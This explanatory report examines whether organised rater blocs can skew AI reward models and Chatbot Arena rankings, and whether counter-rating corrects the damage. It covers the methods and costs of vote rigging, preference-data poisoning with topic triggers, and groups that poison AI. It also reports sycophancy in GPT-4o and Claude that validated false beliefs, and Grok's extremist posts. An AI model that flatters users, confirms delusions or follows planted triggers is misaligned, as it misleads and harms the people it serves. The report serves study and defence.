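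Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a rigger can also help a favourite model by voting in contests between two other models. The Bradley–Terry ranking fits all the scores together, so such a vote can, for instance, lower a close rival. They added 20,000 rigged votes to a replay of the 1.7 million votes. Voting only for the favourite raised it about 4 places on average, while using every contest raised it about 10. They also report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. The models promoted in the main tests started at about 92nd place on average, so these results provide little evidence about whether rigging can lift a model to first place.

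Adding 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the rigger's gain by only about one place. In a smaller and more realistic replay, with 25 models and a program that sometimes misidentified them, a rigger with access to past votes gained about 5 places, and one who could see only the public scores gained about 3.

The top of a ranking can depend on a few votes even when no one is rigging it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and removed them. Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In each of the removed votes, one of the two had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

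This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Still, two visitors with unusual tastes, or two careless clicks, can decide which model comes first. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was far more stable. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgements to change the leader. They credit the questions and the judges, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

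Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users when Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024. The researchers then worked with Arena's developers on further defences, and by January 2025 Arena was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep out automated visitors. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Limits on use make the attack much more expensive. If each account could ask 100 questions a day, moving a model from second to first within a day would take 450 accounts.

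Checks on voting patterns help less. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could detect a rigger who voted at random whenever the favourite was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those contests. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model whose chance of winning, based on the scores, was below 30%. The rigger who used every contest still moved the favourite up at least 6 places. This filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model.

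### Why a leaderboard moves more easily than a reward model

A ranking changes as soon as one score passes another, however small the gap. On Arena's scale, a two-point lead means the higher model should win 50.3% of its contests with the lower one. If one model led another 503 to 497 after 1,000 contests, seven more votes for the second would put it ahead. By contrast, in the rent-control example, where honest raters split 65 to 35, the bloc needed 31 votes for every 100 honest ones.

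A leaderboard also gives each model a single score, and a vote about tax policy counts as much towards it as a vote about cooking. To slant a reward model, a bloc of raters has to change how the model scores a whole class of answers, and the penalty and any other reward signals may still limit the effect on the language model.

The experiments fit this explanation. The 20,000 rigged votes that moved models about 10 places equalled only 1.2% of the replayed votes, while flipping 5% of a reward model's comparisons had no meaningful effect by itself. The comparison is loose because a change in a model's rank is very different from a change in what it writes. A reward model can also be easy to sway when honest raters are almost evenly divided.

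Moving a model up a leaderboard doesn't change the political slant of its answers either. It could do so indirectly if a developer were testing two versions on the site and released the higher-ranked one. A bloc might then vote for whichever version leaned its way, though none of the replays tested this.

### How close the tests come to a political campaign

None of the tests covered here measured whether poisoned ratings could change a model's opinions on a political question. Fu and colleagues used Trump and immigration as targets but counted only whether the model mentioned them, so an answer praising immigration would have counted the same as one condemning it. *Best-of-Venom* came closer, since its attacks were meant to produce favourable or unfavourable mentions of a name.

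*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to planting an opinion, in this case a negative attitude to AI. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's comparison data and trained two models with DPO. The subject itself was the trigger, so the models were meant to criticise AI whenever a prompt concerned it, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. A bloc that wanted to slant a chatbot's answers about immigration would also want the subject to act as the trigger. Both models became more negative on new prompts, but the preference they had learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. The poisoned share, 10% of the whole dataset, was also large for a single subject.

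The models were also small by current standards. The largest model tested with poisoned preference data had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. It is hard to say whether larger models would be safer. Size made no consistent difference in *PoisonBench*, and Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents for their smallest and largest models.

In all of these experiments, a program or a single team produced every poisoned example, so the poisoners acted in unison. Members of a real bloc would make mistakes. In the rent-control example, if 12 of the bloc's 60 members chose answer A by accident, the score gap would be −0.08 instead of −0.38. Members might also disagree about what they wanted. Some opponents of rent control would reward a blunt one-sided answer, and others might prefer one that looked balanced but left out the best arguments for it. If Hillel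 and colleagues are right that poisoned ratings work because they all push the same way, a divided bloc should achieve less than a program with the same number of ratings. But some variety may help the bloc, because its members would naturally vary their wording, and in Hillel and colleagues' tests with open questions, varied prompts worked about 2.5 percentage points better than a single repeated wording.

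## Evidence from AI systems in use

As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case exists of a bloc of raters changing the politics of a deployed AI model through their ratings. The one-star protests against ChatGPT in app stores did not produce preference data, and researchers rigged Chatbot Arena votes only in replays of past voting records.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence for AI systems than it would be for a review site. Anyone could read the reviews of *The Last of Us Part II*, with their usernames and dates. AI companies rarely publish their users' thumbs up and down, so outsiders usually have only the finished model's answers and sometimes a reward model that a developer has released. They can measure whether these lean politically and then try to work out why.

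### Political leanings in reward models

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

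The researchers then tried to remove the influence of raters' opinions by training new reward models on true and false statements, such as basic scientific facts, instead of human preferences. They used models of three sizes and four collections of statements, after removing the few items with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher. Differences in wording might explain this for one of the collections, but not for the others.

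The lean also varied by topic. In the regression for the three open models, left-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements about taxes scored about 0.1 points higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written better statements for one side, and the topics mostly reflect American politics. The reward models are also old and small by current standards.

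Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a less simple pattern in seven open reward models. Elle took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had each model score every possible answer. If $r_c$ is the score of answer $c$, the formula

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Elle compared these with the shares of people in 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer.

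The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 comparatively well, but people with more extreme political views comparatively badly. The ranking of the political and income groups was largely the same across the seven models, so the pattern isn't due to one unusual model.

Two of the seven models, UltraRM and one from Open Assistant, appear to be ones in which Fulay and colleagues had found a left lean. Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things. Elle's method compares how answers are spread, so a reward model whose scores differ little between answers will look most like a group whose members disagree. Suppose a model gives equal scores to four answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, it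 gets 0.83 against a group split evenly between the two middle answers, but only 0.5 against a group that unanimously chose "strongly agree". This may partly explain why the models matched people with extreme views so badly.

### A lean without a campaign

A reward model gets some of its values from its base model, the language model it is built on, as well as from preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

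Reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". In the Gemma group, an average of five of the ten top answers were about relationships, and none were about individual goals. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version still scored forms of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

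Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training. They calculated what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, using the kind of score DPO uses, weighted so that very unlikely answers counted for little. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models, and the gap generally grew with model size. They also trained their own reward models on the two bases, using the same data and settings for both, and the difference persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data.

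This study shows how values can enter a reward model without any rater putting them there, though it doesn't explain the left lean, because a preference for freedom over love is not a political position. A political lean alone is therefore not evidence of a campaign, since it could come from the base model, from training on facts, or from sincere raters who happen to lean one way. A politically neutral model doesn't rule out a campaign either, because a bloc of right-wing raters could have cancelled an earlier lean to the left.

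A sudden change between two versions would be more informative, especially if it affected only one subject. But if the developer had changed the base model and the preference data at the same time, outsiders could not tell which was responsible. The developer could check by retraining the reward model without the suspicious ratings and comparing the results, but outsiders can't do this because they don't have the ratings.

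### The flattering update of GPT-4o

The clearest public example of user ratings changing a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. The episode had nothing to do with politics, and there is no sign that anyone organised it.

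OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it named several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of the user, and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not estimate the effect of the ratings separately.

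OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the model's sycophancy. The company had let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. But it judged their reaction partly by their thumbs up and down, the same kind of feedback it had used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users over the experts. It later said that trusting the users had been the wrong decision and that it would add a sycophancy test.

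Skewing a model would be harder for a political bloc than it was for GPT-4o's users. Most people enjoy agreement, so those users' ratings tended to push the model in one direction, whereas honest ratings of answers about rent control would push both ways. But a political slant would be harder to notice. Flattery can appear in any kind of conversation, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's within days. A slant on rent control would appear only when someone asked about housing, and would hardly affect an average over all conversations. A test for political slant would help only if it covered the bloc's chosen subject.

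### Meta's trouble with thumbs

Meta also had trouble with user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would give an answer a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

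The researchers concluded that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs up when a character asked a useful clarifying question, but gave one when they got the final answer. The model that predicted ratings therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, and this rewarded flattery.

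The share of positive reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role play and making images, so a model could predict reactions from the activity rather than the answer. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of Meta's model higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but users engaged with that version less. Meta ended up using predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only as extra scores to help rank candidate answers for a training set.

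Nie and colleagues' decision to stop using thumbs ratings directly as the training target would also limit the influence of a bloc of raters, though they did not give manipulation as a reason. Meta also caps each character at 3% of the conversations it selects for training, so that popular characters don't dominate. This cap would restrict a bloc that gathered around one political character, but the bloc could spread its conversations over many characters.

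The noise in ordinary ratings offers little protection by itself, because organised raters could avoid the habits that made Meta's data so hard to use. They could agree to rate the exact answer they wanted to promote, even in the middle of a conversation.

### Thumbs on Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence services were persecuting them, and in others it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word.

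Fewer than 10% of the rated interactions showed a moderate or severe risk of this kind, but users gave these a thumbs up more often than average. When someone appeared to have acted on Claude's words or moral judgements against their own values, ratings were well below average, often because the person already regretted what they had done. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Honest users might reward a convincing but false political answer for the same reason.

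The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It too sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so the problem is not limited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The share of risky conversations rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers could not tell why. New Claude models had come out shortly before, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and different kinds of people may have started giving feedback. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, without tracking users across conversations, so they could not have detected a hundred people repeatedly rating political answers the same way. Anthropic's security staff may have other records,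 but someone who saw only the ratings could easily mistake a campaign for an ordinary change in who was giving feedback.

### Users with aims of their own

Some people, acting alone, give feedback for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what people wrote after receiving an answer, using conversations from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

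The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these exchanges and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request. In the Arena collection, many users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. The toxicity comparison is rough because it relied on an AI system to sort users' messages into praise, complaints and neither, and that system was right only about 55–60% of the time.

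These people acted alone, and they probably wanted a particular answer rather than a change to future models. But training on their praise could make a model more willing to comply with improper requests.

Developers also have good reasons to keep using feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had AI models revise answers from real conversations, with and without showing them the user's complaint. A larger model resolved the issue 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the complaint raised the rate from 26% to 53%. An AI judge produced these figures, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

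Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. For the larger model, another AI judge picked that revision as the better of the two only 34% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge could underestimate how useful the complaints were. But a written complaint contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a developer can check its claims.

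The researchers left out complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. An AI system classified 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It is harder to classify a complaint that an answer about gun control is biased, since the user may have found a real error or may just want the model to agree with them.

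### Musk's request for "divisive facts"

In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and the AI company xAI, asked people on X to reply to his post with "divisive facts" for training xAI's chatbot Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek (2025) confirmed the request in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, Musk planned to have a new version of Grok correct its training data, then retrain the model on the result.

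This may be the closest documented case of a political crowd offering to shape a deployed model, but it was not a review bomb, because the owner had asked for the replies and people wrote statements instead of rating answers. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on the replies.

The following month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI temporarily took it offline. This is poor evidence that the replies had affected Grok, because only days earlier xAI had told it in its standing instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Experts told Czopek that both the instructions and the material Grok draws on, including posts on X, had probably contributed.

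Earlier changes to Grok's instructions had also caused problems. In February, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. Someone with access to the instructions can change a chatbot's politics without retraining it, but a bloc of raters can affect it only after the developer trains on their ratings. If a chatbot's politics change overnight, an edit to its instructions is a more likely cause than a rating campaign.

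### Organised groups around chatbots

Other groups have tried to influence AI systems uninvited. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group called r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Such groups post false stories, written like personal experiences, for AI systems to pick up. They once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Trump had died of rabies. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the movement aims to make the chatbots useless, which is different from making them lean left or right.

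Companies also try to manipulate AI systems for profit. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence what the two services told users.

These groups supply text rather than ratings. An AI search summary also draws on current web pages, so a false claim in it doesn't mean the underlying model has learned anything. Such a group could also upvote its members' Reddit replies in the hope that a developer would train on the votes, but it is unknown whether any has tried this.

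Organised political groups have also used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One used ChatGPT to write comments and make images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. These users had a political aim, worked together and could have rated ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI banned them for producing propaganda to post elsewhere.

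The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had disrupted a much larger coordinated campaign, involving more than 15,000 accounts. The people behind it were instead trying to distil ChatGPT's model, which means training another model on its answers in order to copy it. If each account had given one thumbs up, the campaign would have produced more than 15,000 ratings, far more than the 200 that changed how a small model wrote code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

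A well-funded group can therefore open enough accounts for a large rating campaign. OpenAI did catch this attempt to copy a model, but copying usually takes a great many questions, which makes it easier to spot. Members of a rating bloc could use ChatGPT like anyone else and give a few thumbs up a week.

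## Whether counter-rating corrects a skewed score

If a developer does not detect a bloc of raters, other users can try to undo its effect on the score by rating the other way. Whether they succeed depends on what counts as undoing it.

Counter-rating removes a campaign's effect on the number if it returns the score to the value it would have had without the campaign. It is harder to make the score track quality again, so that better products score higher than worse ones and a product's score changes when the product does. It is harder still to keep the score from misleading readers, so that they can choose as well as they would have with honest ratings.

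Counter-rating can return a score to its original average but leave it less responsive to later changes in quality. Suppose 100 diners give a restaurant an average of 4 stars out of 5. Then 50 strangers give it one star over the owner's politics, and the average drops to 3. If 150 supporters respond with five stars, the average is 4 again, but two thirds of the ratings now come from the two campaigns. If the cooking then gets worse and 20 new diners give two stars, the average falls only to 3.9, whereas it would have fallen to 3.7 with the diners' ratings alone.

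The extra ratings can also have effects that don't show in the average. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* describes research on apps in which doubling the number of manipulated one-star reviews was associated with a 9.2% better ranking, or 68 places, and doubling the number of manipulated five-star reviews with an 11.1% better ranking. If the number of reviews itself lifts an app, counter-raters who restore its average score will not return it to its earlier ranking.

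Even an honest average may not help readers much if they want different things. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) paid people to take one of two quizzes, with a safe payment for those who declined both. Each participant saw the average ratings from earlier participants. When the same quiz was easier for everyone, the ratings raised earnings. When one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50, the ratings left average earnings unchanged and shifted money towards whichever age group the early ratings favoured. Separate averages for each age group did raise earnings. Nobody was running a campaign, so the problem came from combining ratings from people who were suited to different quizzes. A film that divides its audience politically may have the same problem, in which case counter-rating that restored its old average would not help readers much.

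### False votes on a news site

The best-known evidence that crowds correct a skewed score comes from *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some new comments a false first vote and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A press report republished by Observatório da Imprensa gives 4,049 false upvotes and 1,942 false downvotes.

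*Social Influence Bias: A Randomized Experiment* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) found that a false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A false downvote led some people to add downvotes and others to correct it with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out in the final scores.

This corrected the average score, returning it to what it would have been without the false votes, but the scores of individual comments may not have recovered. If some comments ended up lower because their next few readers followed the false vote, and others ended up higher than they would have without it, the average would be the same but the scores would be a less reliable guide to which comments were good.

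The crowd corrected unfair criticism but not unfair praise. False upvotes spread on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. People who answer a review bomb with tens are adding unfair praise themselves, so if they overshoot, other users may follow them instead of pulling the score back.

Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. Taylor adds that false votes drew attention to a comment and attracted more votes. On a site where most votes are upvotes, some of the apparent correction could be ordinary votes from people who would otherwise have skipped the comment.

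### Why Reddit gave a different answer

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with comments. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores of about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments, excluding their own votes.

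| Experiment | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant change | 37% lower |

On Reddit, the crowd did not correct false downvotes. The percentages are rough because a few very popular posts dominate Reddit's averages, but comparisons of posts that don't rely on averages showed the same pattern.

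Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference to visibility. The other site listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where readers would see it. Reddit orders comments largely by votes and shows only 200 by default, so in a long thread one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment from people who might have countered the downvote. False votes on comments also had less effect when cast half an hour or more after the comment was posted.

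Many items get too little attention to be corrected. Most of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier report on the same posts, estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view.

Correction worked better where people already knew the product. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016), in *Culling the Herd*, persuaded a telecommunications company to shuffle a menu of popular films and the number of likes shown beside each one. Over 24 weeks, 22,043 customers rented films from this menu. Films moved up received 33% fewer likes than films that had earned the same place, and films moved down received 30% more. Both kinds returned to their proper positions fairly quickly. Each place moved had an 84% smaller effect on the quarter of films with the most IMDb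 votes than on the rest.

The researchers tentatively suggest that customers resisted the false rankings because they had heard about the films elsewhere. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about tenancy law often has no such outside knowledge.

### One false vote and a campaign

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed six earlier studies and ran a new experiment in which many people chose in turn after seeing what others had picked. In every trial of the new experiment, the better option eventually became the more popular one, even though it had started far behind.

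His explanation is that people only partly follow the crowd. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if they decided alone, but by chance 95% of the first choosers pick it. If the next group is the same size and ends up halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of it will choose A, and A's overall share will fall to 75%. Later choosers see weaker support for A and choose it less often, so its share keeps falling towards 15%. A can stay ahead for good only if people choose it at least as often as those before them did.

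A campaign changes this calculation because its members keep voting. Suppose a bloc makes up a fifth of all later choosers and always picks A, while everyone else still ends up halfway between 15% and A's current share, $s$. The share then settles where

$$s = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.15 + s}{2}$$

which gives 43%. If the other choosers had ignored the crowd, the bloc would have raised A's share only to 32%. People's tendency to follow others partway lets a single early error fade, but it enlarges an error that a bloc keeps feeding.

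A bloc can also choose when to act and what to target. Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts* describes a project, funded by Radio Free Asia, whose researchers easily sent posts to the front page of a Reddit forum on network security. They had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, but could still push a post down from 70 points to 30. They advised starting soon after a post appears, to push it low enough that users stop seeing it.

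However, a campaign is easier to notice than a single vote and may provoke organised opponents, as happened with *The Last of Us Part II*. None of these voting experiments included an organised opposing group.

### Two groups acting on one system

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) simulated two organised groups that changed their own data to influence a learning system. The first system sorted résumés into ten occupations, and the second recommended films.

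In the résumé test, each group put an unusual character after every 20 words of its members' résumés and relabelled those résumés with an occupation of its choice. The researchers trained a small language model on 20,000 résumés, including the altered ones. A group succeeded if the model then gave its chosen occupation to new résumés containing its character. A group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time when acting alone could see its success rate fall to about 25% when another group acted too.

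When both groups used the same character for different occupations, they conflicted directly and both became less successful. Groups using different characters for different occupations could also clash, because the model's tokenizer, which splits text into units, treated two of the rare characters as identical. The groups were sending the same signal without knowing it, and one needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair of characters, which the model could tell apart, a second group sometimes helped the first.

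The film test looks more like counter-rating, because some groups raised ratings and others lowered them. Karan and colleagues formed groups of 10, 20 or 50 users from a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. Promoters changed their ratings of ten films to 5, and demoters changed theirs to 1. The researchers then measured how often the program put those films among a user's top ten recommendations. Groups helped each other when they had the same aim and hindered each other when their aims were opposed. Group size had the largest effect on success, and similarity in members' tastes had a much smaller one.

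However, each group acted on the films its own members rated highest, and in the main test the researchers drew the groups from users with tastes as different as possible. Any overlap between their targets would have been a coincidence. The group demoting films was also lowering its own favourites, which a real group would be unlikely to do. The result shows that campaigns about different items can interfere through a shared model, but it does not show what happens when one group tries to cancel another's ratings of the same item.

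The direct conflict over one character comes closer to counter-rating, but both groups were trying to impose a false label rather than restore the true one. The researchers counted how often each group got its chosen occupation, not how often the model gave the correct one. One group's campaign can therefore fail without the model being corrected, because a résumé that escapes that group's false label may receive the other's.

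### What the theory adds

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out a minimum success rate for each group when several act on one classifier. If the classifier always picks the most common label for the data it sees, their result for groups that can change both the text and its label is

$$S \geq 1 - q\,\Delta\,\frac{u}{a} - \xi\,\frac{o}{a}$$

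Here $S$ is the group's success rate, $a$ is its share of the data, $u$ is the share from ordinary users, and $o$ is the share from groups with other targets. The group's signal appears in at most a fraction $q$ of the ordinary data and a fraction $\xi$ of the other groups' data, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary data favour a different label.

If a signal never occurs in ordinary data, the middle term is zero. A group's guaranteed success rate against an equally large opponent using exactly the same signal is then 1 − 1, or zero. The guarantee rises to 50% if the opponent is half the group's size, and to 90% if the opponent is equally large but only a tenth of its data carries the signal. These are minimums, so the group may do better.

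A year later, the same team refined this in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026). Groups that want the same label for the same signal count as one large group, while equal groups that want different labels for it lose their guarantees. The team also tested the guarantees on classifiers trained on synthetic data and American census data. Boosted decision trees met the guarantee in all 60 tests, and logistic regression, a simpler method, met it in 58.

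Researchers found that it is generally harder to erase an association than to plant one. A group that plants a signal can choose something that seldom appears in ordinary data, while a group that wants to erase an existing association has to outweigh all the data that support it. This could help counter-raters on a widely discussed question where most people reject the bloc's view, because ordinary ratings already push against the bloc. On a question that few people rate, counter-raters must supply almost all of the opposing data themselves.

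The theory concerns classifiers, which output only the winning label. If two opposing blocs cancel exactly, the ordinary data determine the label, and the original one can return. A reward model also learns the size of the gap between two answers' scores. In the rent-control example, adding as many counter-raters as there were raters in the bloc restored less than half of the original gap.

### What counter-rating needs

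Counter-raters need to see a score to know which way to vote and when to stop. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of 17,525 users that supports this. Reddit shows each user's reputation as a number, and users who lost two points were more likely to post again if the first digit changed (101 to 99) than if it didn't (102 to 100). They tended to keep posting until the number recovered. But these users were defending their own reputations, and people may care less about someone else's score.

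Volunteers trying to offset the bloc's ratings usually cannot see how a company's reward model scores answers. If the model is open, they can download it and see how it scores two answers, but not how it would have scored them without the bloc. They can also watch a chatbot's answers, but these change only when the developer releases a newly trained model, and may change for reasons unrelated to the ratings. If the volunteers keep rating until the answers look right, they could continue for months after they have cast enough votes, and the next version might be skewed the other way.

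Counter-rating also depends on the public noticing that a score is skewed. Press coverage drew attention to the review bombing of *The Last of Us Part II*, but someone who asks a chatbot about rent control sees a single answer with nothing to compare it to. Conversations in an app are private, so other users never see the prompts and answers that a politically motivated bloc is rating.

Counter-raters could write their own prompts about rent control. Because a reward model applies what it learns to similar answers, their ratings might offset the bloc's even if they rated different conversations. But they would have to guess what the bloc was rewarding. If its members favoured polite answers that left out the tenants' best arguments, counter-raters who marked down angry, one-sided answers would not correct that bias. They might also interfere with a different group by accident, as the résumé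 groups did.

Counter-raters also need access to the rating process. If a few politically motivated annotators got through a data vendor's hiring, the public could not vote against them. Both sides can rate responses in an app or vote on a forum, but a developer who copies a forum's votes in March will not receive the corrections people make in April, even though the forum's score may then look fully repaired.

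Finally, the two sides need comparable numbers, and equal numbers are often not enough. Offsetting the bloc of 60 exactly took about 111 counter-raters, who also needed to know the honest split. In the theory of Battiloro and colleagues, a group likewise needs to know the other groups' sizes and methods to work out its chances, and they suggest the platform could publish a combined figure. An AI company could do this too, but one that knew enough about the blocs to do so could probably deal with their ratings itself. Counter-raters cannot rely on ordinary feedback to make up a shortfall, since most of it concerns other subjects.

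### A limit on the bloc, and a second bias

The best argument for counter-rating is that it can prevent the worst result without restoring the exact score. With a weak penalty in training ($\beta$ of 0.1), the model in the rent-control example gave the balanced answer 99.8% of the time after honest ratings and about 2% after the bloc had voted. If 60 counter-raters join in, the gap of 0.27 gives

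$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.27/0.1}} \approx 0.94$$

so the model gives the balanced answer about 94% of the time. Most of the behaviour returns, though most of the gap does not. This works because honest raters preferred the balanced answer and the counter-raters matched the bloc. A counter-campaign half that size would leave the votes tied at 95 each, and the model would give each answer half the time.

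Counter-rating can also reveal a dispute. On a review site, readers who see many ones and tens have reason to doubt the average, which may help them even if the number stays wrong. A developer who keeps individual votes and their dates could notice a rush of opposing ratings on one subject and investigate. If the developer keeps only net votes, the dispute is hidden, because a net total of zero could mean no votes or a thousand each way.

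However, counter-raters add a second set of ratings meant to win. In the example, the two blocs cast 120 of the 220 votes, so honest raters become a minority. The result depends heavily on which side can recruit more people, and each side has a reason to recruit again when the other does. An unorganised minority of sincere raters loses influence whichever bloc wins. Developers would also find it harder to identify the original bloc, because its opponents would behave in much the same way.

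In van de Rijt's experiment and on the film menu, the false start faded because enough people chose what they liked, not because they voted strategically. Volunteers could copy this by asking more people to rate honestly. If 300 more raters compared the two rent-control answers and split 65 to 35 like the original group, the gap would be 0.26, almost the same as with 60 counter-raters. It therefore takes about five honest recruits to match one counter-rater. But however many honest recruits join, they cannot push the gap past its honest value, provided the volunteers recruit people who disagree with them as readily as people who agree.

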